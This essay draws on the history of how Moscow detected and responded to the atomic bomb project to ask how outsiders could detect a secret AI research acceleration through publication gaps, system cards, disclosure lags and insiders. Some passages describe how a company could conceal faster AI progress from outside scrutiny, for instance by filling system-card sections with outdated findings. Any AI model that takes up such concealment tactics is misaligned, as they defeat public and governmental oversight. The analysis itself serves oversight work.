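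All this checking used up some of the time that the spies had saved. Kurchatov told Pervukhin that the intelligence let Soviet physicists bypass many very laborious stages of the work. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Laboratory No. 2, estimate that it saved about a year. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which would mean the spies saved two or three years.

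## Why Moscow acted, and how slowly, 1942–1949

On 10 October 1941, days after the NKVD summarised the British MAUD report, one of its department heads wrote to Beria about nuclear work abroad and the need to organise similar work in the Soviet Union. Kovalchuk and colleagues list his memorandum among the holdings of Russia's foreign intelligence archive. Almost a year passed before Stalin ordered physicists to resume uranium research, and nearly four before he made the bomb a priority.

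A government that wants to respond to a secret project has to detect it, believe the evidence and act on it. Soviet intelligence detected the British project quickly, since the MAUD committee had finished its report only in July. Believing the evidence and acting on it took much longer. The table shows time in months since the memorandum was sent to Beria.

| Date | Step | Months since 10 October 1941 |
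|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1942 | Stalin orders the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research | 12 |
| 11 February 1943 | The State Defence Committee puts Kurchatov in charge of the science | 16 |
| 12 April 1943 | The Academy founds Laboratory No. 2 | 18 |
| 3 December 1944 | Beria takes over the project from Molotov | 38 |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin creates the Special Committee and starts a crash programme | 46 |
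| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet test | 95 |

### The order of September 1942

Stalin's first order instructed the Academy, and Ioffe in particular, to resume research into nuclear energy and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It did not tell anyone to build a bomb. According to *Атомная эра*, the Academy had to set up a special laboratory, and three institutions had to try separating uranium-235. One of them employed Fritz Lange, who had designed a centrifuge with Maslov and Shpinel before the war.

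This was a cheap way to respond to evidence that Stalin may have only half believed.

Few people knew about the order. In *Тайна «атомной тетради»* ("The Secret of the 'Atomic Notebook'"), Sergei Buylo (2018) names the five men on the distribution list for the full text. Ioffe was one of them, but neither Kurchatov nor Khlopin was, although Khlopin chaired the Academy's uranium commission. In a memorandum of January 1943, Khlopin seemed puzzled, perhaps annoyed, that nobody had consulted him. Vernadsky, whom the Academy had evacuated to Kazakhstan, knew even less, and in March he wrote to the Academy's leaders to urge them to revive the commission.

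The work soon fell behind schedule. Laboratory No. 2 was formally established eleven days after the report on the bomb was originally due, although Kurchatov had headed it since 10 March and its staff had already started work. By then the February order had set a new deadline of 5 July, and Kurchatov sent Molotov his account of the laboratory's work on 30 July.

Kurchatov had not been the obvious choice to lead the project. Ioffe declined because of his age. Molotov later recalled that Kapitsa had told him the atomic bomb was a weapon for the future and not for this war, so Molotov turned to Kurchatov, the youngest candidate and still little known. In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway says that Kurchatov wondered whether the project was the right thing to do in wartime and whether he was the right person to lead it.

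### What prompted the order

The best-documented cause of the order is a short letter in which Ioffe and Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defence Committee's science representative, proposed to the committee a research centre for atomic weapons. *Атомная эра* treats the letter as the basis of the order, and Holloway says Ioffe drafted the order itself.

Kaftanov described the committee's meeting in a memoir that a magazine published in 1985, after his death, and that Buylo summarises. He recalled that several powerful agencies, including the state planning agency Gosplan, opposed the centre, and that Stalin paced the room and then said, "It must be done." Kaftanov was recalling this long after the war, and his side had won, so his account may be more dramatic than the meeting was. But the order exists, and it assigns the work to the Academy much as the two men had proposed.

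Kaftanov named Flerov's letter to him as one reason he had been persuaded. Army intelligence, the GRU, also sent him material on foreign nuclear work in August 1942, about three months after Khlopin had asked for it.

Kaftanov also remembered a notebook. It came from Colonel Ilya Starinov, a specialist in mines and sabotage who was helping to defend Rostov-on-Don. Early on 23 February 1942, men from Starinov's battalion took part in Soviet raids on German garrisons on the Sea of Azov. In a letter to Buylo's father for New Year 1975, Starinov recalled that one of them, Maksim Repin, had brought back a thick notebook full of formulas, graphs and diagrams. Starinov showed it to university lecturers in Rostov who knew German, then took it to Kaftanov's assistant, the chemist S. A. Balezin, who decided that it was a serious discussion of using atomic energy in war.

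Kaftanov gave a different account, in which Ukrainian partisans killed a German officer and gave the notebook to Starinov, who delivered it in April. An NKVD report on the raid, written four days later, does not mention a notebook. Buylo's explanation is that Starinov kept the notebook from the NKVD and passed it directly to Kaftanov's office.

The notebook probably existed, because both men remembered it reaching Kaftanov's office and their accounts differ too much for one to be a copy of the other. Its contents are much less certain. Published descriptions range from a list of German institutes to sketches of a bomb. A later book on military intelligence identifies the owner as a German nuclear physicist named Hans Vandervelde, but nobody has explained what a nuclear physicist was doing near Taganrog. Kaftanov mentioned the notebook alongside Flerov's warning, so the evidence doesn't support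 Buylo's belief that the notebook set the Soviet project in motion.

Buylo and *Атомная эра* cite the same memoir but differ on what Kaftanov said prompted him to write to the committee. Buylo reports that it was Flerov's warning and the notebook, while *Атомная эра* gives Flerov's letter and the GRU's material.

*David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* (1996), a critical review of Holloway's book, argues instead that Beria directed atomic espionage from the start of the war and was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the British and American plans, early in 1942. The reviewer also thinks Holloway too readily assumed that Stalin made every important decision himself.

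The dates count against this view. According to Buylo, Beria did not send Stalin the memorandum drafted in March 1942 until 6 October, eight days after Stalin signed the order. The reviewer may have taken the date of the draft for the date of delivery. Beria could have told Stalin about the British plans in person, since both men sat on the State Defence Committee, but this is a guess.

Kovalchuk and colleagues at the Kurchatov Institute offered a compromise in 2025, writing that the country's leaders "heeded the opinions of a number of scientists, supported by intelligence". This is probably right, but the main intelligence papers they cite from that autumn, Beria's memorandum of 6 October and Kurchatov's assessment of 27 November, were both written after the order. If intelligence supported the scientists in September, it was more likely the material that the GRU had sent to Kaftanov.

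Holloway's account fits the dates better. In the same interview, he says information about German work on a bomb got to Stalin "by a different route" from the MAUD report. He does not say what the route was, but it could have been the notebook. News of German work on a bomb may well have alarmed Moscow more than news of British work, because Germany was invading the Soviet Union.

Flerov's letter, the GRU's material and the notebook all seem to have reached Stalin through Kaftanov and Ioffe, and the surviving evidence does not show which of the three mattered most. The NKVD's information was much better, but there is little sign that it influenced the order. It became important a few weeks later, when Kurchatov was allowed to read it.

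### The dispute over credit

According to Buylo, even academic publications in Soviet times followed the official line that Soviet scientists had built the bomb entirely by themselves and that Flerov's letter to Stalin had started the work. Officials dismissed talk of Klaus Fuchs as "imperialist propaganda". Most of the physicists believed the official line because Kurchatov had hidden the source of his ideas from them.

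The intelligence service's documents came out first, in 1992, when a Russian journal for the history of science published a set covering 1941 to 1946. About a year and a half later, the same journal introduced a memoir under the title *Копенгагенская операция советской разведки* ("The Copenhagen Operation of Soviet Intelligence"). Its editors pointed out that the papers of everyone else involved, from physicists and engineers to guards and prisoners, were still in secret archives.

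Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes a "bitter dispute" over how much the physicists and the spies had each contributed to the bomb. The physicists were now learning that much of what they thought they had discovered had come from spies. Holloway says they found it especially hard that Khariton, who had led the design of the bomb, had known this and never told them. National pride was at stake, and so was the standing of two institutions. If the spies had contributed most, the bomb would seem to confirm that Russia could keep up with the West only by stealing or borrowing.

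In May 1996 more than 300 people met at Dubna to discuss the history of the Soviet atomic project. Project veterans and Russian historians gave almost all of the more than 100 papers, and some veterans were speaking publicly about their work for the first time. By then there had been several years of public argument about who deserved the credit, which may have affected what the veterans chose to remember.

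The state began publishing its own collection of documents on the project only in 1998 (see the bibliography of *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001). For about six years before that, the intelligence service could support its case with documents it had selected itself, while the physicists relied mostly on memory. Readers who trusted documents over memory would therefore have tended to favour the intelligence service's account.

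Two of the older sources on the 1942 order are valuable because they predate the public dispute between physicists and intelligence officers. Starinov wrote his letter for New Year 1975, and Kaftanov died in 1978. Neither man was neutral, however, and Kaftanov's memoir appeared only in a form that a Soviet magazine was allowed to print. A notebook captured in battle may have been easier to mention in print than Soviet agents in London and New York.

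More recent accounts tend to credit both intelligence and the physicists. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that intelligence saved the physicists from mistakes but would have been useless without their own calculations and proofs. This is a reasonable summary of the project as a whole, but it does little to explain who persuaded Stalin in September 1942.

### Twenty kilograms of uranium

Stalin committed very little at first. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, Kurchatov began with 20 kilograms of uranium, a gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles, ten apartments, 500 square metres of space, and some steel and other metals. In December 1942 the physicist Abram Alikhanov proposed taking no more than ten people from his own laboratory and Kurchatov's.

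The project grew but stayed small. In 1944 Laboratory No. 2 had about 100 staff and a budget of 4 million roubles, and the government planned to produce 500 kilograms of uranium metal for it. The first Soviet reactor needed nearly 50 tons of uranium. Kurchatov had started with about 0.04% of that, and the 1944 plan would have brought him to about 1%.

Uranium was the worst shortage. In November 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered uranium to be mined, and in July 1943 Kurchatov asked for 100 tons by the end of 1945. He wrote in early 1946 that until May 1945 he had only 7 tons of uranium oxide and no hope of getting the 100 tons he needed until 1948.

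In his September 1944 complaint to Beria, Kurchatov also blamed the other organisations involved, writing that many were making no progress because nobody was in overall charge and they underestimated the problem. Mikhail Pervukhin, who supervised the project from day to day, had already proposed in May that Beria should head a council on uranium. Stalin gave Beria responsibility for the work that December, and it began to move faster.

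Even then, nobody seems to have asked for a huge programme. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov requested another 400 people for the laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, were working on the whole Soviet project in early 1945, making it about the size of the German one. By then Kurchatov had spent two and a half years reading intelligence about the much larger American effort.

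### After Hiroshima

Stalin created the Special Committee on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Beria chaired it, and two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Kapitsa, were scientists. A new directorate took charge of building the plants. In January 1946 Stalin met Kurchatov for an hour and told him to work on a "Russian scale" and to spare no expense. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, most of them in mining and construction.

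Cathcart (1994), in *Fear and loathing in the Soviet nuclear cellar*, finds Beria's fear of a Western trick the most appealing of Holloway's explanations for the slow Soviet response, and says that Hiroshima left the Kremlin with no excuse for further doubt. Beria's doubts explain much of the delay in the first year, when he held back the MAUD report.

Doubts about the intelligence explain less of the delay over the next three years. Kurchatov was convinced by November 1942 and told Molotov so, and Stalin later signed several orders expanding the work. But Kurchatov could not take factories or uranium away from the war. The New York Review of Books notes that he lacked heavy water for one type of reactor and had too little uranium for the other. Even a government that fully believed him would have struggled to supply them while the German army occupied much of the country's industrial land.

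These obstacles are hard to separate from a lack of will. After August 1945 the Soviet Union, though devastated, built its first reactor in 16 months, which suggests that it could have done more earlier. But peace had freed workers and factories, and the physicists had also been lucky. Searching Germany that spring, Khariton and Isaak Kikoin had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov thought this saved a year on the first reactor. If Stalin had begun a crash programme in September 1942 and it had taken the same four years, he would have had a bomb in autumn 1946. It would almost certainly have taken longer, because Germany still had the oxide in 1942.

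Earlier detection would have helped very little, because Moscow had the British conclusions within about three months of their completion and did not use them for a year. Flerov learned nothing from the journals that the NKVD didn't already know. But he pressed his conclusions on officials who had not seen the NKVD's files, and one of them, Kaftanov, took his conclusions to the State Defence Committee.

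The crash programme also had delays. Kurchatov had first promised bombs for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would be late. The first reactor started on 25 December 1946, and a much larger one for making plutonium followed in June 1948. The larger reactor later had to shut down for repairs, and the enrichment plant produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

The Soviet Union tested its plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb had varied widely. According to Holloway, the test might have stayed secret if the United States had not just finished setting up a system to detect distant explosions. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the explosion three weeks after the test.

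Beria wanted proof at every stage. When Kurchatov started the first reactor, Beria asked, "Is that it?" and how he could be sure it was running. When a physicist at the plutonium plant showed him a piece of the metal and told him to feel its warmth, Beria replied that someone could have heated it. He went to the 1949 test, and shortly after the explosion he drove over to Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched the American tests in the Pacific in 1946, and asked whether it had looked the same.

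## What silence from AI companies would show

Flerov could learn something from a gap in the journals because American physicists had published so much on fission, papers on that subject in particular had stopped appearing, and he knew what should have come next. In 2025 and 2026, these conditions only partly held for AI companies.

AI companies publish little about how they make their models, though they publish plenty about what the models can do. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method. Its main rivals have since disclosed similarly little about their best models. So there is no steady flow of papers on these methods that outsiders could notice suddenly stopping.

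A company announces products, safety tests and research results separately, so it could stop announcing one while continuing the others. Recognising the gap would take expertise. Outside mathematicians can judge an AI model's proof, but few outsiders know enough about current training methods to say which papers to expect next. Most people with that knowledge work for the companies.

### Four gaps an outsider might notice

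Papers on a promising training method could stop appearing without any secret acceleration. A company would rather not teach its rivals a method that works, and researchers rarely write up one that has failed. In 1940, by contrast, physicists wanted to publish, and Gregory Breit had to organise a committee to withhold their papers. Even generous disclosures leave a lot out. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used to obtain them.

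A halt in researchers' publications would be better evidence of a secret project if the project needed many of them. Rudolf Peierls could judge the German effort from lecture lists because a crash programme would have taken most physicists away from their university departments. An AI project may need very few people. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the core team was three researchers, and their final push took two months.

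Suppose that each of the three normally publishes two papers a year, at random times. The chance that one of them publishes nothing in a given two months is

e^(−2 × 2/12) = e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.72

and the chance that all three publish nothing is 0.72³, or about 37 per cent. Someone who had been watching exactly these three people would have learned little from their silence. In a company with hundreds of researchers, some group of three is always quiet.

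Researchers' names may also appear less often in publications because AI does more of the work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a proof that came entirely from an AI system would misrepresent what people and machines contributed. If AI researchers adopted the same rule for their own field, human authors would gradually disappear even from the papers of a company that published everything.

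An unreleased model is even harder to notice. The only sign outsiders can see is a halt in new releases, and the company may keep releasing other models. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it said probably marked the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's president ended the press briefing with that phrase. By then OpenAI already had a better model, which had been running on a famous mathematics problem for more than a day. *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* (Kanchwala) reports that OpenAI described this model as more capable than Astra. On 22 September the company released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but not the stronger one, so anyone judging OpenAI by its launches that month would have seen no pause.

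Companies also hold models back for ordinary reasons. Alexander Wei, who led the Olympiad team, said OpenAI had no plans to release that model or a similar one in the following months because it was strictly a research project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. Astra needed stronger safeguards before its release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published two days earlier, that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

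Unreported results are the most common gap, because most people prefer to report their successes. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten mathematics problems, each with no progress on its main result for at least a decade. The company put the cost at under $2,000 a problem. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A month later the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500, which would make the success rate about 2 per cent.

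In October OpenAI did give a total, reporting that its newer model had attempted about 4,000 problems and made enough progress on 372 of them, about 9 per cent, for the company to publish. Leech and colleagues contrast this with the 45 per cent OpenAI had announced earlier, though the two sets of problems may not have been equally hard. Without such totals, outsiders who see only the successes will think a model more reliable than it is. If the company also withholds some successes, they may underrate the model instead, and they cannot tell which mistake they are making.

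### The odds for AI

Silence has so many ordinary explanations that it is likely even when nothing unusual is going on. Suppose it is 90 per cent likely if a company is secretly accelerating and 60 per cent likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 10 per cent chance of secret acceleration only to about 14 per cent. As with the gaps Flerov found, a second or third silence would add little, because one change of policy could produce them all.

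On the same figures, continued announcements from a company lower the chance of an acceleration from 10 per cent to about 3, because they are 10 per cent likely with an acceleration and 40 per cent likely without one. But OpenAI's launches in September 2026 suggest that an accelerating company is much more than 10 per cent likely to keep announcing results. A company can sell one model and use a better one for its own research. If an accelerating company is as likely as any other to keep making announcements, the announcements are no evidence either way.

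Silence would be stronger evidence if a company stopped publishing something it had been publishing regularly. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, are the best place to look for such a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on how the company used the model internally. So does its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, which also has a section on "AI Self-Improvement Capabilities" next to those on biology and cybersecurity. If the next card covered biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, OpenAI could hardly justify the omission as commercial secrecy, since it had published that kind of information weeks earlier.

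The table compares these observations, again with illustrative figures and a starting chance of 10 per cent.

| Observation | Likely with an acceleration | Likely without one | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General silence | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Announcements continue | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 3% |
| Announcements continue, and an accelerating company makes them just as often | 40% | 40% | 1 | 10% |
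| Only the self-improvement section disappears | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |

The missing section is strong evidence of an acceleration because, although it is only 40 per cent likely if there is one, it would be very rare otherwise. But an outsider would probably never see it. A company that wanted to hide an acceleration could keep the section and fill it with vague or outdated findings, much as General Groves gave captured German agents a harmless story to send home. Companies also normally publish a system card when they release a model, so if a company kept its best model internal, there might be no card for an outsider to check.

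OpenAI has assessed AI self-improvement in its system cards since April 2025, starting with the card for its o3 and o4-mini models. By November 2026, it had done so for about as long as scientists had been researching fission when American papers on the subject became scarce in the summer of 1940. That record is long enough for an omission to stand out, and each further card that includes the assessment would make a later omission more informative.

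### How long capabilities stayed hidden

Companies have several times revealed models that nobody outside could use. In February 2026, a physics paper credited the proof of its main formula to "a new internal OpenAI model", according to a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026). The same month, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May, it announced that a forthcoming model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

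Each announcement revealed that a model existed, but not how long OpenAI had had it. OpenAI disclosed Astra on 1 August and released it 33 days later. Those dates show how long the public waited for the model after learning of it, but not how long OpenAI had been using it before August, which is what matters for detecting a secret acceleration.

The best-documented case is the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for smooth fluid flow in three dimensions can break down. It had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that the equations can break down.

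*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison 2026) quotes OpenAI's timeline. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It set its internal model to work on all the open ones, encouraged by what it called a "step change" in the model's performance. The model ran as thousands of copies, called agents, that worked in parallel and sent each other messages. They had the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent started. Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

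The rumour came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They published in a hurry, by 8 September, after learning that a team at OpenAI was working on something similar. This case is the closest Anthropic parallel with known dates, though the secret was a result and not necessarily a model.

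The 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October came from the same internal model as the Navier–Stokes proof, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). Around 45 per cent of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the others the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) links to one of the withdrawn papers, which is in a folder dated 18 September. Some other folders are dated 7 October, the day after the release, so the dates may record revisions, in which case the paper existed even before 18 September.

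| What was hidden | Existed by | Disclosed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough | 15 August 2026 | By 8 September | At most 24 days |
| OpenAI's model stronger than Astra | 1 September | 8 September | At least 7 days |
| That model's Navier–Stokes proof | 5 September | 8 September | 3 days |
| One of the October manuscripts | 18 September | 6 October | At least 18 days |

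The newest case looks even faster. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI dated six papers 4 December and that they were public by the 5th. The papers describe spaces that are topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere but have a different smooth structure, which disproves a well-known conjecture. According to a separate build report, Lean accepted the proof of one such example. But the date on a finished paper doesn't show when the idea behind it first worked.

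A company's silence can reveal little about its progress. In Zulip Chat Archive's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), someone responded to OpenAI's Olympiad result in July 2025 by asking Oliver Nash, formerly of Google DeepMind, whether the lab had anything to share. Nash said that he had nothing to share, no longer had current inside knowledge, and did not expect those who had it to say anything. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that its model had also reached the gold-medal standard. Its staff would presumably have been just as quiet if the model had failed.

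All these lags come from companies that chose to disclose, so they are weak evidence of how long a company could hide a capability. Suppose companies make twenty breakthroughs in January, announce ten a month later, and hide the other ten for three years. At the end of the first year, an outsider would see ten one-month lags and conclude that secrets come out quickly. The average for all twenty would be 18½ months. A physicist who measured publication delays in 1942 would have made the same mistake, because the plutonium letters of 1941 did not appear until 1946.

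Insiders estimate longer lags than those measured. In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote, in a post quoted by Willison, that staff at a leading laboratory "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". Brown added that the Olympiad result was an exception because it was so new that it had surprised many people inside the company.

The companies' disclosures were also mostly mathematics. A proof gives outsiders a good idea of how capable a model is, but OpenAI could publish hundreds of proofs without revealing how much the model was speeding up the company's own AI research. The remark about a "step change" was one of the few hints about pace, and OpenAI made it only after the change had happened.

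### Reasons to show and reasons to hide

AI companies have so far gained a great deal from showing what they can do, because striking results attract customers, investors and recruits. Willison described OpenAI's ten proofs in August as the company's turn "to flex", after Anthropic had published cryptography findings from its Claude Mythos Preview model. Competition also prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, which it started the day it heard a rumour that someone else might have a solution. When it published the result, it revealed that it had a stronger model than the one it had launched five days before. Without the rumour, it might have kept quiet about the model for longer.

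Joliot had similar reasons to publish in 1939, and American physicists agreed to stop publishing in 1940 partly because their rivals abroad already had. AI companies' rivals still announce results every few weeks, and a company that stopped on its own would lose customers and recruits to them.

If this incentive is strong, silence could be evidence against a secret acceleration. A company whose research had suddenly sped up would have more to boast about, so a quiet company would be more likely to have nothing to show. Suppose a company has a 30 per cent chance of staying silent if its research has accelerated and a 60 per cent chance if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and silence lowers a 10 per cent probability of an acceleration to about 5 per cent. An outsider who doesn't know whether the company would rather publicise an acceleration or hide it cannot tell whether its silence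 should raise or lower that probability.

AI companies may have less incentive to announce or release their best models once AI does most of the research. A company whose models can replace junior researchers has less need to impress recruits. Computers that serve customers are not available for research, so selling the best model would slow research. Announcing an acceleration could also push rivals to spend more, attract foreign spies, or prompt a government to halt the project or take it over. The company could still earn money from older and cheaper models.

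Money is the weakest part of this argument. Training and running such models takes billions of dollars, and investors like to see growing sales. If several companies are close together, one company's older models will compete with the others' newest and earn less. A company far ahead of its rivals, or one funded by a government, could hide its best model for longer. It could also show the model privately to a few investors.

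A long silence would stand out. OpenAI announced new results in mathematics or physics in at least six months of 2026. If it normally does so in about half of all months, and each month is independent of the last, the chance of six quiet months in a row is 0.5⁶, or less than 2 per cent, so outsiders could reasonably conclude that the company had changed its policy.

If an AI company went silent, outsiders would still not know why, and there is already an innocent reason for it to do so. On 29 September 2026 an independent group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models. Constantin reports the group's concern that this testing would create a "two-tier system", in which the companies get far ahead of everyone else in the field. A week later OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts, all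 from a private model. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice about how to publish, but also that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences. If OpenAI later did what the mathematicians asked, it would stop announcing results from private models, and to outsiders this could look just like the start of a secret acceleration.

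A company that wanted to hide faster progress would probably keep releasing models on its usual schedule, because silence would be conspicuous. But if its research had sped up, each release might improve on the last by more than before, and outsiders could measure the difference with their own tests. To prevent that, the company would have to release weaker models than it could and risk a rival releasing better ones.

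## Insiders, spies and official access at AI companies

Some people inside an AI company will know if AI has sharply sped up its research, whatever the company publishes. The Soviet Union got its best information about the bomb from people inside the British and American projects, and outsiders might hope to learn about a secret AI acceleration from insiders too.

### What the atomic spies could pass on

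Known Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project. Most of them spied out of political conviction. Theodore Hall, the young Los Alamos physicist, told the Soviets that he would trust no other country with "such a terrible thing".

No foreign government has that kind of following among AI engineers today. Some might still spy out of patriotism, or because they believe that software should be open to everyone. Money could also matter more than it did in the 1940s. An atomic spy risked decades in prison or execution, while someone who sells a company's secrets may expect only dismissal or a lawsuit, even though stealing trade secrets is a crime.

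The spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material, enough to describe machinery as well as principles. They could not pass on a good researcher's sense of which experiment to try next, because that is hard to write down. A rival trying to copy an AI company's work would also lack that sense, but would not need it just to learn whether the company's research had sped up. An insider could report that in a sentence, with a rough figure for the pace.

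American counterintelligence was hampered because the FBI and army intelligence, which shared the job of catching spies, disliked each other, and because the project needed too many talented physicists to turn away everyone with communist sympathies. AI companies also depend on scarce talent. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Treating them all as suspects would be unjust and could backfire. In the 1950s the United States deported the Chinese-born rocket engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations, and he went on to build missiles for China.

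### How well AI companies keep secrets

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness that the leading companies guarded their research little better than an ordinary start-up. He thought thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, though perhaps only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

Harris and Harris (2025) claimed in *America's Superintelligence Project* that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. They had interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers at the companies and former intelligence officers. They also wrote that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does, because American agencies, unlike China, are not free to spy on American companies.

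Much of their evidence is anonymous testimony, and they were arguing for much tighter security, so the evidence a reader can check doesn't justify "almost certainly". The companies have also had time to improve their security since April 2025, when the claim was published. But their explanation of why Beijing might be better informed than Washington does not depend on any particular break-in.

AI Frontiers describes a RAND scale with five levels of protection for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company at the top level could withstand the best state hackers, who belong to organisations of 1,000 people or more. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, because most staff do not need to read the weights directly. Such rules would help prevent theft but would do much less to hide an acceleration in research,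 because an employee who never sees the weights can still notice that months of work now take weeks.

Keeping a model internal makes it harder to study. Once a company sells access to a model, outsiders can query it as often as they like, and rivals can train their own models to imitate its answers. Outsiders can't query an unreleased model, so they need someone inside the company or have to break in.

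In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered business systems at Anthropic. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that this took them less than 12 hours. *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026), relaying a Washington Post report, states that the agents reached information including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen limited information about IT, sales and personnel, but said that its model weights, source code and customers' conversations were safe. It also said that it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had blocked the access the same day, and it accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

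If Anthropic is right, its most valuable property was safe. But a spy looking for signs that AI progress is accelerating might learn more from meeting transcripts and job offers than from source code, much as Peierls learned from lecture lists.

A second case is still before the courts. OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room on 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer nine days later, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and a judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

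Prosecutors have not charged the former OpenAI engineer with espionage. They allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that they also allege a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his family. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports the defence's reply that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that the defence was treating their investigation as finished. On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

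So far, the case is not evidence that a state spied on OpenAI. It suggests that AI can help a company guard its secrets, since OpenAI said it used its own models to examine the device and identify the employee it accuses.

### When AI does the research

Companies may find secrets easier to keep once AI does most of the research. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI agents, and the company would no longer have to hire junior staff and share secrets with them. Unlike employees, agents do not socialize outside work, meet journalists or move to a competitor. The company can read everything they write and erase their memories. It could also use AI to monitor the remaining staff and to give each team only the information it needs. The Americans had to build a closed town at Los Alamos to get similar protection against leaks by human scientists.

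The number of people who know matters a great deal. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of revealing the secret in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for two illustrative values of *p*. The lower value is close to the upper limit on the share of people in the Manhattan Project who are known to have been spies.

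| People who know | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% |

A company probably could not limit knowledge of a secret AI project to 30 people. The MAUD report probably leaked through a minister's private secretary. At an AI company, accountants see what the computers cost, lawyers draft the contracts, directors approve the budget and engineers keep the machines running. Some of them would work out what was happening.

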